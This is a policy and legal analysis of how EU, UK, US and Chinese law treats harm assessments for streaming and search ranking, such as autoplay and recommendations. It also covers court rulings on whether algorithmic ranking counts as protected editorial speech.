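Data protection law comes closer to requiring a harm assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any company, whatever its service, must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Detailed profiling of millions of viewers could qualify. The company must describe the risks and its measures against them, but it needn't publish the result. The assessment covers only harm that comes from using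 personal data, which includes harm from personalised recommendations but mostly excludes harm from autoplay, since the next episode is the same for everyone.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

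The DFA is based on the relationship between a business and its customer, so it doesn't matter who supplied a streaming service's films. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the DFA would apply to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is. Its Article 10 would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface.

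Article 17 deals with what the Commission calls addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among them. The main requirement is that people be able to turn such features off. According to Stanciuc, this would apply to features that are meant to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee would do so.

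The law very probably covers streaming. Netflix sells subscriptions to consumers in the EU, which makes it a trader, and autoplay is one of the named features. The exceptions that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog mentions concern financial services, property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions. Free services would also be covered. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a practice can be unfair even if it makes people spend only time, not money.

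The industry seems to expect the law to apply to it. Streaming Media's *Not Every Recommendation Is a Trap* (2026), published before the proposal, argued that a service for "a community of enthusiasts" should not face the same rules as a platform that shapes a continent's choices. Germany's newspaper and magazine publishers complained in *Scharfe Kritik von BDZV und MVFP* (2026) that a leaked draft would add bureaucracy and endanger the digital press. The small streamers have a point about population-level harm, since the same shift in sleep produces a thousandth as many cases on a service with a thousandth of the audience. But an off switch is a much lighter burden than a yearly assessment, and it helps an individual viewer equally on a service of any size.

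On Netflix, the switch might change little, because members can already turn autoplay off and many seem not to know they can. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that it rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal also reports that 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents chose to take part and already favoured regulation, so their answers are weak evidence of what ordinary viewers want.

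ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy, objects to the whole category. Its head of European technology policy says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally describe television and books. The objection to the wording is reasonable, because the Netflix experiment found longer viewing but did not diagnose addiction. But lawmakers don't need a diagnosis to justify letting people turn off a feature that keeps them watching longer than they meant to. They could define the features by that measurable effect, which would also make the rule easier to enforce.

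A duty to assess was apparently under discussion before the proposal. The Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report* describes a possible "fairness by design" obligation, which could include assessing interfaces, recommendation systems and algorithms in advance. Commentators describe Article 17 as requiring a switch instead, and the proposal appears to have no equivalent of the DSA's yearly assessment. A company would still need to judge which features it could "reasonably foresee" would encourage compulsive use, but it could do so without measuring anything or publishing its reasons.

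It is also uncertain whether a ranking algorithm could count as an addictive feature. None of the features that Domínguez de Olazábal names is itself a ranking algorithm. Autoplay is easy to switch off, but a home page has to show its titles in some order, so switching off ranking would require a default order, such as popularity or release date. Sibony and colleagues mention a power that would apparently let the Commission update Article 17 later by itself.

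The general rules on unfairness might cover ranking where Article 17 doesn't. Under the proposal, a consumer may be vulnerable because of her age, a disability, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair her judgement. If a service used signs of distress to keep such a person watching, a consumer authority might call that unfair. But the authority would have to prove its case afterwards, probably with data that only the company has.

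### The KIDS Act proposal and the Dutch bill

The Commission had proposed another law, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that the two proposals differ in scope and are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act would cover seven listed categories of service, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*: social networks, video-sharing platforms, app stores, online games, platforms for online games, AI companions and general chatbots. Some provisions would also apply to operating systems. Video on demand, search engines, music services and news sites aren't on the list. Video-on-demand services don't qualify as video-sharing platforms, because that category covers services that lack editorial responsibility for the videos they carry. Spotify might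 be covered because of the video podcasts that people upload to it, if these are an essential enough part of the service.

Article 9 prohibits social media and video-sharing platforms from being designed or run in ways likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire's examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Autoplay for a nine-year-old watching a cartoon on YouTube could therefore breach the KIDS Act, but if she watched the same cartoon on Netflix, she would have only the DFA's off switch, which she or a parent would have to find.

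The proposal contains one assessment duty. Dreyer explains that a video-sharing platform made for younger children could admit those under 13, through a parent's account, only after publishing a risk assessment. It would also have to switch off recommendations and search for these children. The assessment would therefore cover a service without a recommender, so it could be useful to parents but would provide no information about the effects of ranking.

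Dreyer also explains why the Commission wrote the KIDS Act around design. Member states have traditionally judged which films and programmes are unsuitable for children, since that is a matter of culture. Recommenders, default settings and notifications work largely independently of the content, so the EU can regulate them under its power over the internal market. The same argument would support an assessment duty for streaming services, because their autoplay and home pages are equally independent of national views about particular films. The legal basis therefore does not explain why the Commission left these services out.

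A Dutch proposal has a broader aim. According to Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026), a member of the Dutch parliament has proposed a law banning harmful addictive design features on all digital platforms. Whether the ban would cover Netflix depends on how the bill defines a platform. If it does, Dutch law matters more than the country's size suggests, because Netflix runs its European business from Amsterdam.

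In a 2023 case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't impose general obligations on online services established in another member state. A Dutch ban might therefore bind Netflix but not YouTube, which is based in Ireland, or Spotify, which is based in Sweden. That would be almost the reverse of the DSA's coverage. Unlike an assessment, a ban would also require lawmakers to decide in advance which features do harm, when the evidence for most of them is still thin.

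### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where users can come across one another's material. All of them, whatever their size, must assess the risk from illegal content. Those that children are likely to use must also assess the risk from content harmful to children. On services with user uploads, the children's assessment must consider features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example.

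Britain's Online Safety Act defines a search engine more broadly than the DSA does. Its definition includes services that search only some websites or databases, as long as they search more than one. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in November 2024 that this can include generative AI tools, so the Act can cover an AI search company without designating it first. Netflix's search box is excluded because it searches a single catalogue. News publishers' own sites are exempt in practice, even if readers can comment on the articles. The Act covers podcasts uploaded to Spotify because they are material from users.

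Netflix falls under the Media Act 2024 instead. The Act lets the government place major on-demand services under a new Ofcom code on harmful and offensive material, similar to the one for television, and requires Ofcom to review protections such as age ratings. As in the EU, these rules cover programmes and warnings, not the order in which a home page lists programmes.

British data protection law is the exception, because its Children's Code requires a data protection impact assessment from online services that children are likely to use. The code, which has applied fully since 2021, expressly covers video and music streaming, search engines and news websites. The regulator also warns against using children's data to keep them online with features such as autoplay. Netflix therefore has to assess some risks to British children, though it doesn't have to publish the assessment. It has a similar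 duty towards adults only if its use of their data is high-risk.

California copied much of this code in 2022. Its law would have required companies to assess whether their algorithms could harm children and whether their services used features such as autoplay to keep people using them longer. It applied to most large businesses with online services that children were likely to visit, so it would have covered streaming services. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking the assessment duty. The court found that the duty probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to give opinions about harmful content and act as censors for the state. Maryland passed a similar law in 2024, with first assessments due by April 2026. NetChoice, the industry group that brought the California case, has challenged Maryland's law too.

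State laws on "addictive feeds" are narrower. New York and California each passed one in 2024, restricting personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws cover only feeds that use material users generate or share, so they don't cover Netflix's home page. In New York, the restrictions depend on detailed rules from the attorney general, who published a draft in September 2025. The Ninth Circuit let most of California's law stand the same month. Neither law requires companies to assess the harm their rankings cause.

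At federal level, drafts of the Kids Online Safety Act go further by naming video streaming services in their definition of a covered platform. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 that the House never voted on, and senators introduced the bill again in May 2025. A service that mainly shows programmes it has selected itself can satisfy the bill by offering parental tools, including a way to limit autoplay of recommended titles for children. The part of the bill that most resembles a harm assessment is a yearly public report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit. Only platforms that mainly carry material from users and have more than 10 million monthly American users would have to publish one, so Netflix would be exempt.

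China's *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation*, in force since March 2022, regulate algorithmic techniques rather than types of service. They cover personalised suggestions, ranking, search filtering and several other uses of algorithms, so they apply to film services, music apps, search engines and news apps. Every provider must regularly review its algorithms, including their results, and must not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Providers must also let users turn off personalised recommendations.

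Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms, submit a self-assessment and undergo a security assessment. Of these systems, only this one requires both streaming and search companies to review how their ranking affects adults as well as children. But under the same rules, companies must promote "mainstream values" and display approved kinds of information prominently on home pages and lists of trending topics. Companies submit the reviews to the state and the public sees little of them, so they provide hardly any evidence on whether requiring such reviews reduces addiction or lost sleep.

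### Who has to assess what

The table covers only duties to assess, not bans or requirements to provide an off switch. "Data risks" means a data protection impact assessment, which the EU requires only for high-risk uses of personal data. The table uses Maryland's law for the United States because there is no general federal duty to assess. The EU proposals column shows the duties those proposals would add.

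| Service | EU law in force | EU proposals of 2026 | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video on demand, such as Netflix | Data risks | Nothing apparent | Data risks to children | Data risks to children (Maryland) | Algorithms and their results |
| Spotify | Data risks; systemic risks if the Commission designates it | Nothing apparent | Illegal and harmful content in uploaded podcasts; data risks to children | Data risks to children (Maryland) | Algorithms and their results |
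| Google Search and Bing | Systemic risks; data risks | Nothing apparent | Illegal content and content harmful to children; data risks to children | Data risks to children (Maryland) | Algorithms and their results |
| Separate AI search services | Data risks; systemic risks if the Commission designates them | Design rules for chatbots, with no assessment apparent | Illegal content and content harmful to children; data risks to children | Data risks to children (Maryland) | Algorithms and their results |
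| A newspaper's own site | Data risks | Nothing apparent | Data risks, if children are likely readers | Data risks, if children are likely readers (Maryland) | Algorithms and their results |
| YouTube | Systemic risks; data risks | A published risk assessment before admitting children under 13 | Illegal content and content harmful to children; data risks to children | Data risks to children (Maryland) | Algorithms and their results |

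## When ranking is an editorial decision

The fifth claim is that services and regulators can do all this without restricting what anyone publishes. Testing it requires knowing which choices need protecting. An editorial decision is a choice of what to offer, or how prominently to present it, based on a judgement of its merit or meaning. An editor makes an editorial decision when she leads with a flood because she thinks it matters more than a football transfer. If software puts the transfer first because a particular reader usually clicks on football, nobody has judged either story, although someone set the software to rank for clicks. Lawyers disagree about whether that makes the ordering editorial.

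### From publishing an item to predicting a click

Four kinds of choice determine what a person sees first:

1. Publishing: someone makes an item available or withholds it.
2. Featuring: someone picks a particular item for a prominent place.
3. Setting the ranking rules: someone chooses the objective, the weights and any penalties.
4. Learned ordering: software applies those rules to data about users' behaviour, and usually nobody looks at the result before the user does.

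Most services combine several of these.

| | Publishing | Featuring | Ranking rules | Learned ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's front page | Editors accept each article | Editors choose the lead | Few, mostly custom | None |
| News home page with three fixed slots | Editors accept each article | Editors fill the three slots | For example, drop articles after two days | Software fills the other places |
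| Netflix row | Staff license or commission each title | Staff may promote a new series | The objective, and the balance between films and games | The titles in the row and their order |
| Search result | Website owners, though the search engine can exclude a page | For example, a helpline above results about suicide | For example, official sources first for election searches | Order estimated partly from clicks |

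Suppose a news home page has 20 places, and software fills 17 of them from a pool of 200 articles. Sorting those 17 by date would not change what the editors chose to publish or feature, because they accepted all 200 articles and still control the top three places. Making the editors move their lead story, however, would override their choice of what to feature. The home page as a whole therefore should not be classified as either editorial or non-editorial.

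Ranking rules are the difficult case. Some depend on a view of the items, such as a rule that demotes celebrity gossip. Others depend only on how people respond. In the earlier example of titles A and B, whoever sets the bonus per play needn't have an opinion about either title. A rule can also serve an editorial aim. A newspaper that wants its readers to see some of the same news could limit how much their recommendations differ, and software that learns from clicks would then be carrying out the editors' policy.

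Publishing, featuring and rules about content therefore need the most protection. A learned ordering needs less, because changing it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about an item, but it still needs some. For example, a government that disliked investigative journalism could require every news site to rank by popularity. The rule wouldn't mention content, but it would push long reports that few people read to the bottom of the rankings.

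### Editorial responsibility in European law

The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, *Directive 2010/13/EU* (2010), defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of programmes and their organisation, which for an on-demand service means their organisation in a catalogue. Netflix chooses its titles and controls the software that arranges them, so on a natural reading its editorial responsibility includes the arrangement, even though no editor sees each member's home page.

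That reading has limits because the directive defines an editorial decision as one taken regularly and linked to the service's day-to-day operation. An editor's weekly choice of which series to promote easily fits that definition. It is less clear that software makes a "decision" each time it sorts a row, and a company may go months without changing the objective the software uses to sort.

Under the directive, a company can also organise videos by algorithm without having editorial responsibility for them. The directive's definition of a video-sharing platform covers services like YouTube, which arrange videos but don't select what people upload. If Netflix and YouTube used identical ranking software, the law would treat the ordering as part of editorial responsibility at Netflix but not at YouTube.

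The definition also doesn't protect a company from regulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Editorial Responsibility* describes editorial responsibility as decisive for which services the directive covers, so a company that has it also has duties, such as following the prominence rule for European works. The directive uses the narrower term "editorial decision" to help determine which member state regulates a company, since that depends partly on where the company makes those decisions.

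The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) turns the same idea into a protection. Article 4 forbids member states from interfering in or trying to influence the editorial policies and decisions of media service providers. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, also titled *European Media Freedom Act*, media services include broadcasting, on-demand video, audio podcasts and press publications. If Netflix's learned rows are editorial decisions, the company could use Article 4 to resist a national rule about its home page. A newspaper could do the same for the 17 places that software fills.

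Article 18 of the Act generally requires the largest platforms to give a media company their reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending its content or restricting its visibility for breaking their terms. Lawmakers evidently accepted that pushing an article down a feed can harm a publisher in much the same way as removing it. But the protection applies only when a platform decides to act against particular content, so a publisher gets no notice when its article drops because fewer people are clicking on it.

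Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, underlies both laws. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994) that Article 10 protects the form in which journalists present information as well as its substance, which would include a newspaper's choice of lead story. A state may restrict this freedom by law if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as protecting health or the rights of others. Preventing lost sleep could count as protecting health, but the state would need evidence that the restriction was proportionate.

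European judges have accepted more interference with editorial choices than American judges usually do. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when Moldova revoked a television channel's licence for repeatedly failing to present political news in a balanced way. In *GC and Others* (2019), people wanted Google to remove links to old reports, some of them about criminal proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a search engine keeps such links, it must arrange the results for the person's name so that pages about the current legal position come first. Neither court was reviewing a system that learns from behaviour, so it remains unsettled how much protection Article 10 gives a learned ordering.

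### American rulings on newspapers and search

The leading American case on editorial choice is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). A Florida law gave political candidates the right to reply in any newspaper that had attacked their record. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it forced editors to print what they would have left out. The Court had some sympathy with the complaint that a few large media companies could manipulate public opinion, but thought government control of their pages would be worse.

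In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York applied this reasoning to search. Eight New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued Baidu, a Chinese search engine, alleging that it left their work out of its US results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit, comparing Baidu to a newspaper editor who decides which stories to run. The case was easier to decide because the complaint alleged that Baidu deliberately designed its algorithms to disfavour certain political views, which is a rule about content on the scale above. Furman saw a strong argument for protecting search results in general, but he didn't have to decide whether a ranking based on links and clicks would be equally protected.

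In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the largest platforms' power to remove, demote or label posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts because they hadn't examined everything the laws covered. The majority nevertheless explained that the First Amendment probably protects Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page when the companies apply their written standards to decide which posts to show and how to order them. The majority reasoned that this holds even if the companies exclude only a few posts, since the organisers of a parade can admit almost everyone and still refuse one group.

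The majority opinion also makes two distinctions that matter for streaming. First, a court has to examine each of a company's functions separately, because the company may be expressing itself in some and not in others. Second, the government can regulate even protected choices if its aim is unrelated to the balance of views. The Court had earlier upheld a rule requiring cable companies to carry local channels because its purpose was to preserve local broadcasting. Texas lost this argument because it openly wanted a different mix of opinions on the platforms. A state that regulated streaming recommendations to help people sleep longer would have a stronger argument.

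### Feeds that only reflect behaviour

*Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects ranking that involves no content standards. In a footnote, the majority wrote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurring opinion that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice even though a machine does most of the deleting. She said the answer might be different for an algorithm that gives each user whatever it predicts that user will like. She also asked whether anyone with free-speech rights has made a choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts are hateful.

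In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a challenge to California's law on addictive feeds, the Ninth Circuit said that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it. An algorithm that merely gives people what they seem to want probably isn't protected. The court didn't decide where any company's algorithm fell in this range, because the trade association that had sued couldn't supply enough detail about each member's feed.

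Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and described their systems. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in August to block the restrictions on personalised feeds. Each company had argued that its feed carries a message such as "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies don't decide what is interesting, because their models predict it from a user's history. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A company expresses no view on cats by showing someone a string of cat videos, whereas its written ban on hate speech expresses a judgement that hate speech is bad.

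Comparing a ranking to a mirror is misleading, because the same viewer would see title A or title B first depending on whether the system maximizes minutes watched or number of plays. The company therefore decides which of her interests to reflect. But the judge can accept this and keep his main point, since choosing minutes over plays isn't a judgement about either title.

Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, a critical commentary, raises two better objections. One is that the First Amendment protects a tabloid editor who prints whatever will sell, even though she makes no moral judgement either. This is right, and shows that the judge's emphasis on morality is too narrow. But the tabloid editor has at least read the story and formed an opinion of its appeal.

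The other objection is that moderation and personalisation can't be separated, because platforms also moderate by lowering an item's rank. The judge did accept that demoting posts can be moderation, but he described it as happening before personalisation, when platforms filter the pool of candidates. Techdirt points out that much of it takes place within the ranking itself. A simple formula shows how the two can be combined there and still be distinguished:

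score = *p* − λ*b*

Here *p* is the predicted chance that this user will watch the video, *b* is 1 if the video breaks a written content standard and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose *p* is 0.50 for video X and 0.40 for video Y, only X breaks the standard, and λ is 0.20. X scores 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, so it ranks below Y, which scores 0.40. If the law forbids the use of personal data, the service has to use predictions for the average user, say 0.45 for X and 0.42 for Y. This changes the predictions but not the penalty, which reflects the company's judgement about X, so X scores 0.25 and still ranks below Y, which scores 0.42.

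It is harder to tell how much of the ranking comes from people's views of the content if one model learns from both clicks and human ratings of quality, because its score has no separate penalty to read off. The company could still find out, at some expense, by training the model with and without the ratings and comparing the results.

The August ruling is provisional. The judge found only that the companies were unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and they have appealed. Later that month the judge refused to suspend the restrictions during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports that the dean of Berkeley's law school and other professors have told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment protects judgements about whether individual messages fit together in a compilation.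 California filed its reply in October.

The California law doesn't cover Netflix, but the judge's reasoning applies fairly well to a Netflix row, whose order also comes from predictions about each member. But Netflix has a stronger claim to be expressing itself through its catalogue, because its staff chose every title. A court could protect that choice, as the Supreme Court protected a cable company's choice of channels, and still find that the order of a row expresses nothing. Netflix argued in the "13 Reasons Why" case that its recommendations are protected speech, but the courts never ruled on that argument.

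### When a recommendation is the company's own speech

A company that claims that its recommendations are its own speech may also become responsible for them. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided, but it doesn't cover what the service itself says.

This distinction decided *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after imitating a "challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her, and her mother sued. The Third Circuit appeals court reasoned that if choosing and arranging other people's videos is a platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody*, then the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't bar the claim. The court added that the outcome might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching, because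 TikTok would then have looked more like a host of other people's videos than a promoter of one.

Other courts have disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit dismissed a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It held that sorting and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, which Section 230 covers. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeal court thought the companies should win either way, because Section 230 protects recommendations if they are part of publishing other people's posts, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the company's own speech.

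*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a similar trade-off, in which a platform with less protection under Section 230 should have more under the First Amendment, but adds that the August ruling calls this into question. The Third Circuit treated TikTok's feed as expressive, while Judge Davila found that it probably isn't. They had different evidence, since the Third Circuit had to rely on the mother's allegations and Judge Davila had statements from TikTok's staff. But if both views prevailed, a platform could be liable for a recommendation as its own speech and have no constitutional protection for it.

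Netflix risks less than TikTok by calling its recommendations speech, because it has less Section 230 immunity to lose. The law wouldn't protect Netflix from claims over a series it made itself. Spotify's position depends on the podcast, since it hosts some that other people upload and makes others itself.

### Three theories of search results

Legal scholars proposed three main answers before these cases arose. All three were writing about search engines.

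Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk, in a 2012 paper that Google commissioned, treated results as editorial judgements. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A search engine chooses which pages to include, how to order them and what to say about them.
2. The First Amendment protects such choices when the editor of a newspaper or guidebook makes them, even if other people wrote the material.
3. Engineers write the algorithms, and build into them their own judgements about what users will find useful.
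4. Search results are therefore protected, although a computer produces them.

The third premise is the weakest, and it has weakened further since 2012. At that time, engineers designed most of the signals by hand, so a ranking reflected many of their judgements about what makes a page good. Newer rankers such as Netflix's GenRec rely far less on hand-made signals. People still choose the data and the objective, but they make fewer judgements about the films themselves.

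Tim Wu argued in *Machine Speech* (2013) that most search results are functional and fall outside the First Amendment:

1. Courts don't protect every transfer of information. They tend to exclude companies that merely carry other people's messages, and communication that mainly serves to perform a task.
2. A search engine mainly helps users to find things.
3. Its results are therefore usually closer to a tool than to a newspaper article.

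Plenty of protected speech is useful, which is a problem for Wu's theory. A restaurant guide also helps people find something, and it clearly expresses its author's opinions. The theory works better for a list of links than for AI-written answers, which look much more like articles.

James Grimmelmann rejected both the editor and the tool in *Speech Engines* (2014). He compared a search engine to an adviser:

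1. A user comes to a search engine with a purpose of her own.
2. Whether a page is relevant depends on that purpose, so a ranking is the search engine's opinion about what will help her.
3. The law should protect honest opinions, because a judge has no better way of knowing what is relevant to her.
4. It need not protect dishonest ones. A search engine that secretly ranks a page against its own view of what would help the user is betraying her trust.

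The table extends the three theories to the earlier examples.

| Ranking | Volokh and Falk | Wu | Grimmelmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's front page | Protected | Protected | Protected, as the editors' own speech |
| Three fixed slots on a news home page | Protected | Protected | Protected, as the editors' own speech |
| Places that software fills on that page | Protected | Probably unprotected | Protected if it honestly serves the reader |
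| Netflix row | Protected | Probably unprotected, although the programmes are protected | Protected if it honestly serves the member |
| Search result | Protected | Usually unprotected | Protected if it honestly answers the query |

All three theories protect an editor's choice of lead story and differ mainly over rankings produced by machine learning. Under Volokh and Falk's theory, almost any rule about ranking would restrict speech, including a rule against autoplay-style tricks in the order of results. Wu's theory would leave a government free to reorder search results for political reasons. This is a serious drawback, because a state could push its critics far down the results without removing any pages.

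Grimmelmann's theory avoids both problems and comes closest to the concerns of a harm assessment, but it is harder to apply to streaming, where users often don't enter a query that shows what they want. A Netflix member who opens the home page at eleven at night may want both an exciting series and eight hours' sleep. If Netflix ranks by what will keep her subscribed and calls the result a list of picks for her, it could honestly believe that what keeps her subscribed is also what suits her. Testing that belief would require comparing what the ranking does for Netflix with what it does for her.

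## How a review could leave publication decisions alone

An official review can suppress lawful material without ordering anyone to remove it. In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission that wrote to distributors about books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it told distributors that it sent its lists to the police. An officer usually visited later to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court found the scheme unconstitutional because the commission's advice worked as a threat.

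A badly written duty to assess harm could have a similar effect to a list of objectionable books, though a yearly study of autoplay is very different from such a list.

### How a report can restrict speech

Vague categories of harm encourage companies to be too cautious. Suppose a documentary about eating disorders earns a streaming service $50,000 a year, and the service's lawyers see a 1% chance that the state would blame it for exposing children to harm. California's 2022 law on the design of children's services set penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence. If 100,000 children could see the film, the maximum penalty is $250 million and the expected penalty could be as high as $2.5 million. Hiding the film is much cheaper, even though the film is very probably lawful. The law gave companies that had substantially met their reporting duties 90 days to correct a violation,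 but the simplest correction might have been to hide the film.

The mitigation measures that the DSA requires can also create pressure. A company that expects a regulator to reject its measures may demote lawful material that the regulator is known to dislike. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton warned him about the amplification of harmful content and reminded him of X's duties under the act. Breton ordered nothing, but he linked a political interview to a law that carries heavy fines. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president.

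Requiring the report may itself compel opinion, because a company that has to write that a series could harm children may not believe it. This objection is strongest in the United States, where the First Amendment protects the right not to speak. The Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers California, considered it in two cases in 2024.

### California's report on harm to children

The first case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), concerned the children's design law, not the law on addictive feeds that the trade association NetChoice challenged later. The design law required a company to report on eight matters, including its algorithms, its use of features that prolong use, and whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company also needed a timed plan to reduce the risks before any child used the service.

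California argued that the duty was about managing data and didn't require anyone to judge content. Its lawyers gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The Ninth Circuit replied that a company can't tell whether this is a risk until it has decided which material about eating disorders is harmful. The judges therefore saw the report as a compelled opinion, and thought the plan to reduce the risks turned companies into censors. It made no difference to them that the reports were confidential.

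The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which allows a law to restrict speech only as much as a compelling purpose requires. They thought California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters, taught families to use them, and enforced existing criminal law.

The court rejected the idea that its ruling threatened all laws that require risk assessments, although the law professor Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, expected it to help overturn others. The court contrasted the children's report with a California privacy rule that requires large data-handling companies to disclose how many people have asked to see, correct or delete their data. The judges wrote that a duty to measure and disclose some kinds of risk "might not create a problem".

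The court also did not decide whether a state could require a report limited to features that prolong use or to the collection of sensitive data. It classed five of the law's eight matters as mainly about content and those two as about design and data. It put algorithms in neither group, so the ruling gives little guidance on a report about ranking.

The case returned to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026. The assessment duty stayed blocked, but the judges lifted the order against much of the rest of the law. They kept the block on restrictions on the use of children's data and on bans on certain manipulative designs, because these rules relied on vague terms such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. The judges thought these terms gave companies no way to deal with harder examples such as "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". A service with millions of young users might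 also be liable whenever a single child was harmed.

Lawmakers can fix much of this by drafting more precisely. The privacy group EPIC points out in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* that newer children's codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use the terms the court rejected. A duty to measure average sleep in a defined age group would also avoid the problem of the single child, because it concerns a rate.

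### California's report on six kinds of speech

Another California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms of service defined each of six kinds of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances. They also had to describe their policies on each kind and say how many posts they had flagged, removed or demoted.

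A trial judge had allowed this, reasoning that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) reversed that decision. The appeal judges thought that a company reveals a political opinion when it explains whether rhetoric from a campus protest counts as hate speech, or whether claims of election fraud count as misinformation. When California called the law a transparency measure, they replied, "transparency into what?" They noted that companies would face a public backlash whichever policy they reported, even if it was not to define the terms.

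The judges didn't decide whether the state could require a general description of how a company enforces its rules, without reference to those six categories. Goldman (2024) notes in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that a separate duty to post the terms of service survived because X had not appealed on that point, though he thinks that duty has serious constitutional defects too. California later settled and accepted a permanent ban on enforcing the reporting provisions, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*.

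In August 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan upheld a New York law that X had called a carbon copy of AB 587. The judge, John Cronan, compared the reports the law requires to calorie labels (Stempel, 2026). Burger King chooses to sell more fattening food than a salad chain does, but the number of calories is still a fact. The comparison is only partly convincing, because laboratories can agree on the calories in a burger, whereas the state chose which political controversies the companies had to address. Minutes of sleep are closer to calories than either state's categories are.

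A New York law requires platforms to have a policy on hateful conduct. In June 2026 the state's highest court concluded that the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, because companies don't have to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports.

Maryland's similar children's code remains in force, although a judge has let NetChoice's challenge to it proceed, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

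| What the company must report | Law | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a service could expose children to harmful content | California, 2022 | Blocked |
| Policies on six kinds of speech named by the state | California, AB 587 | Permanently blocked |
| Much the same | New York | Upheld by a trial judge |
| Its terms of service | California, AB 587 | Not blocked |
| How many privacy requests it received | California's privacy rules | In force, and cited by the Ninth Circuit as purely factual |
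| Risks to children from the use of their data | Maryland | In force, under challenge |
| Only its use of features that prolong use | None of these | Left undecided |

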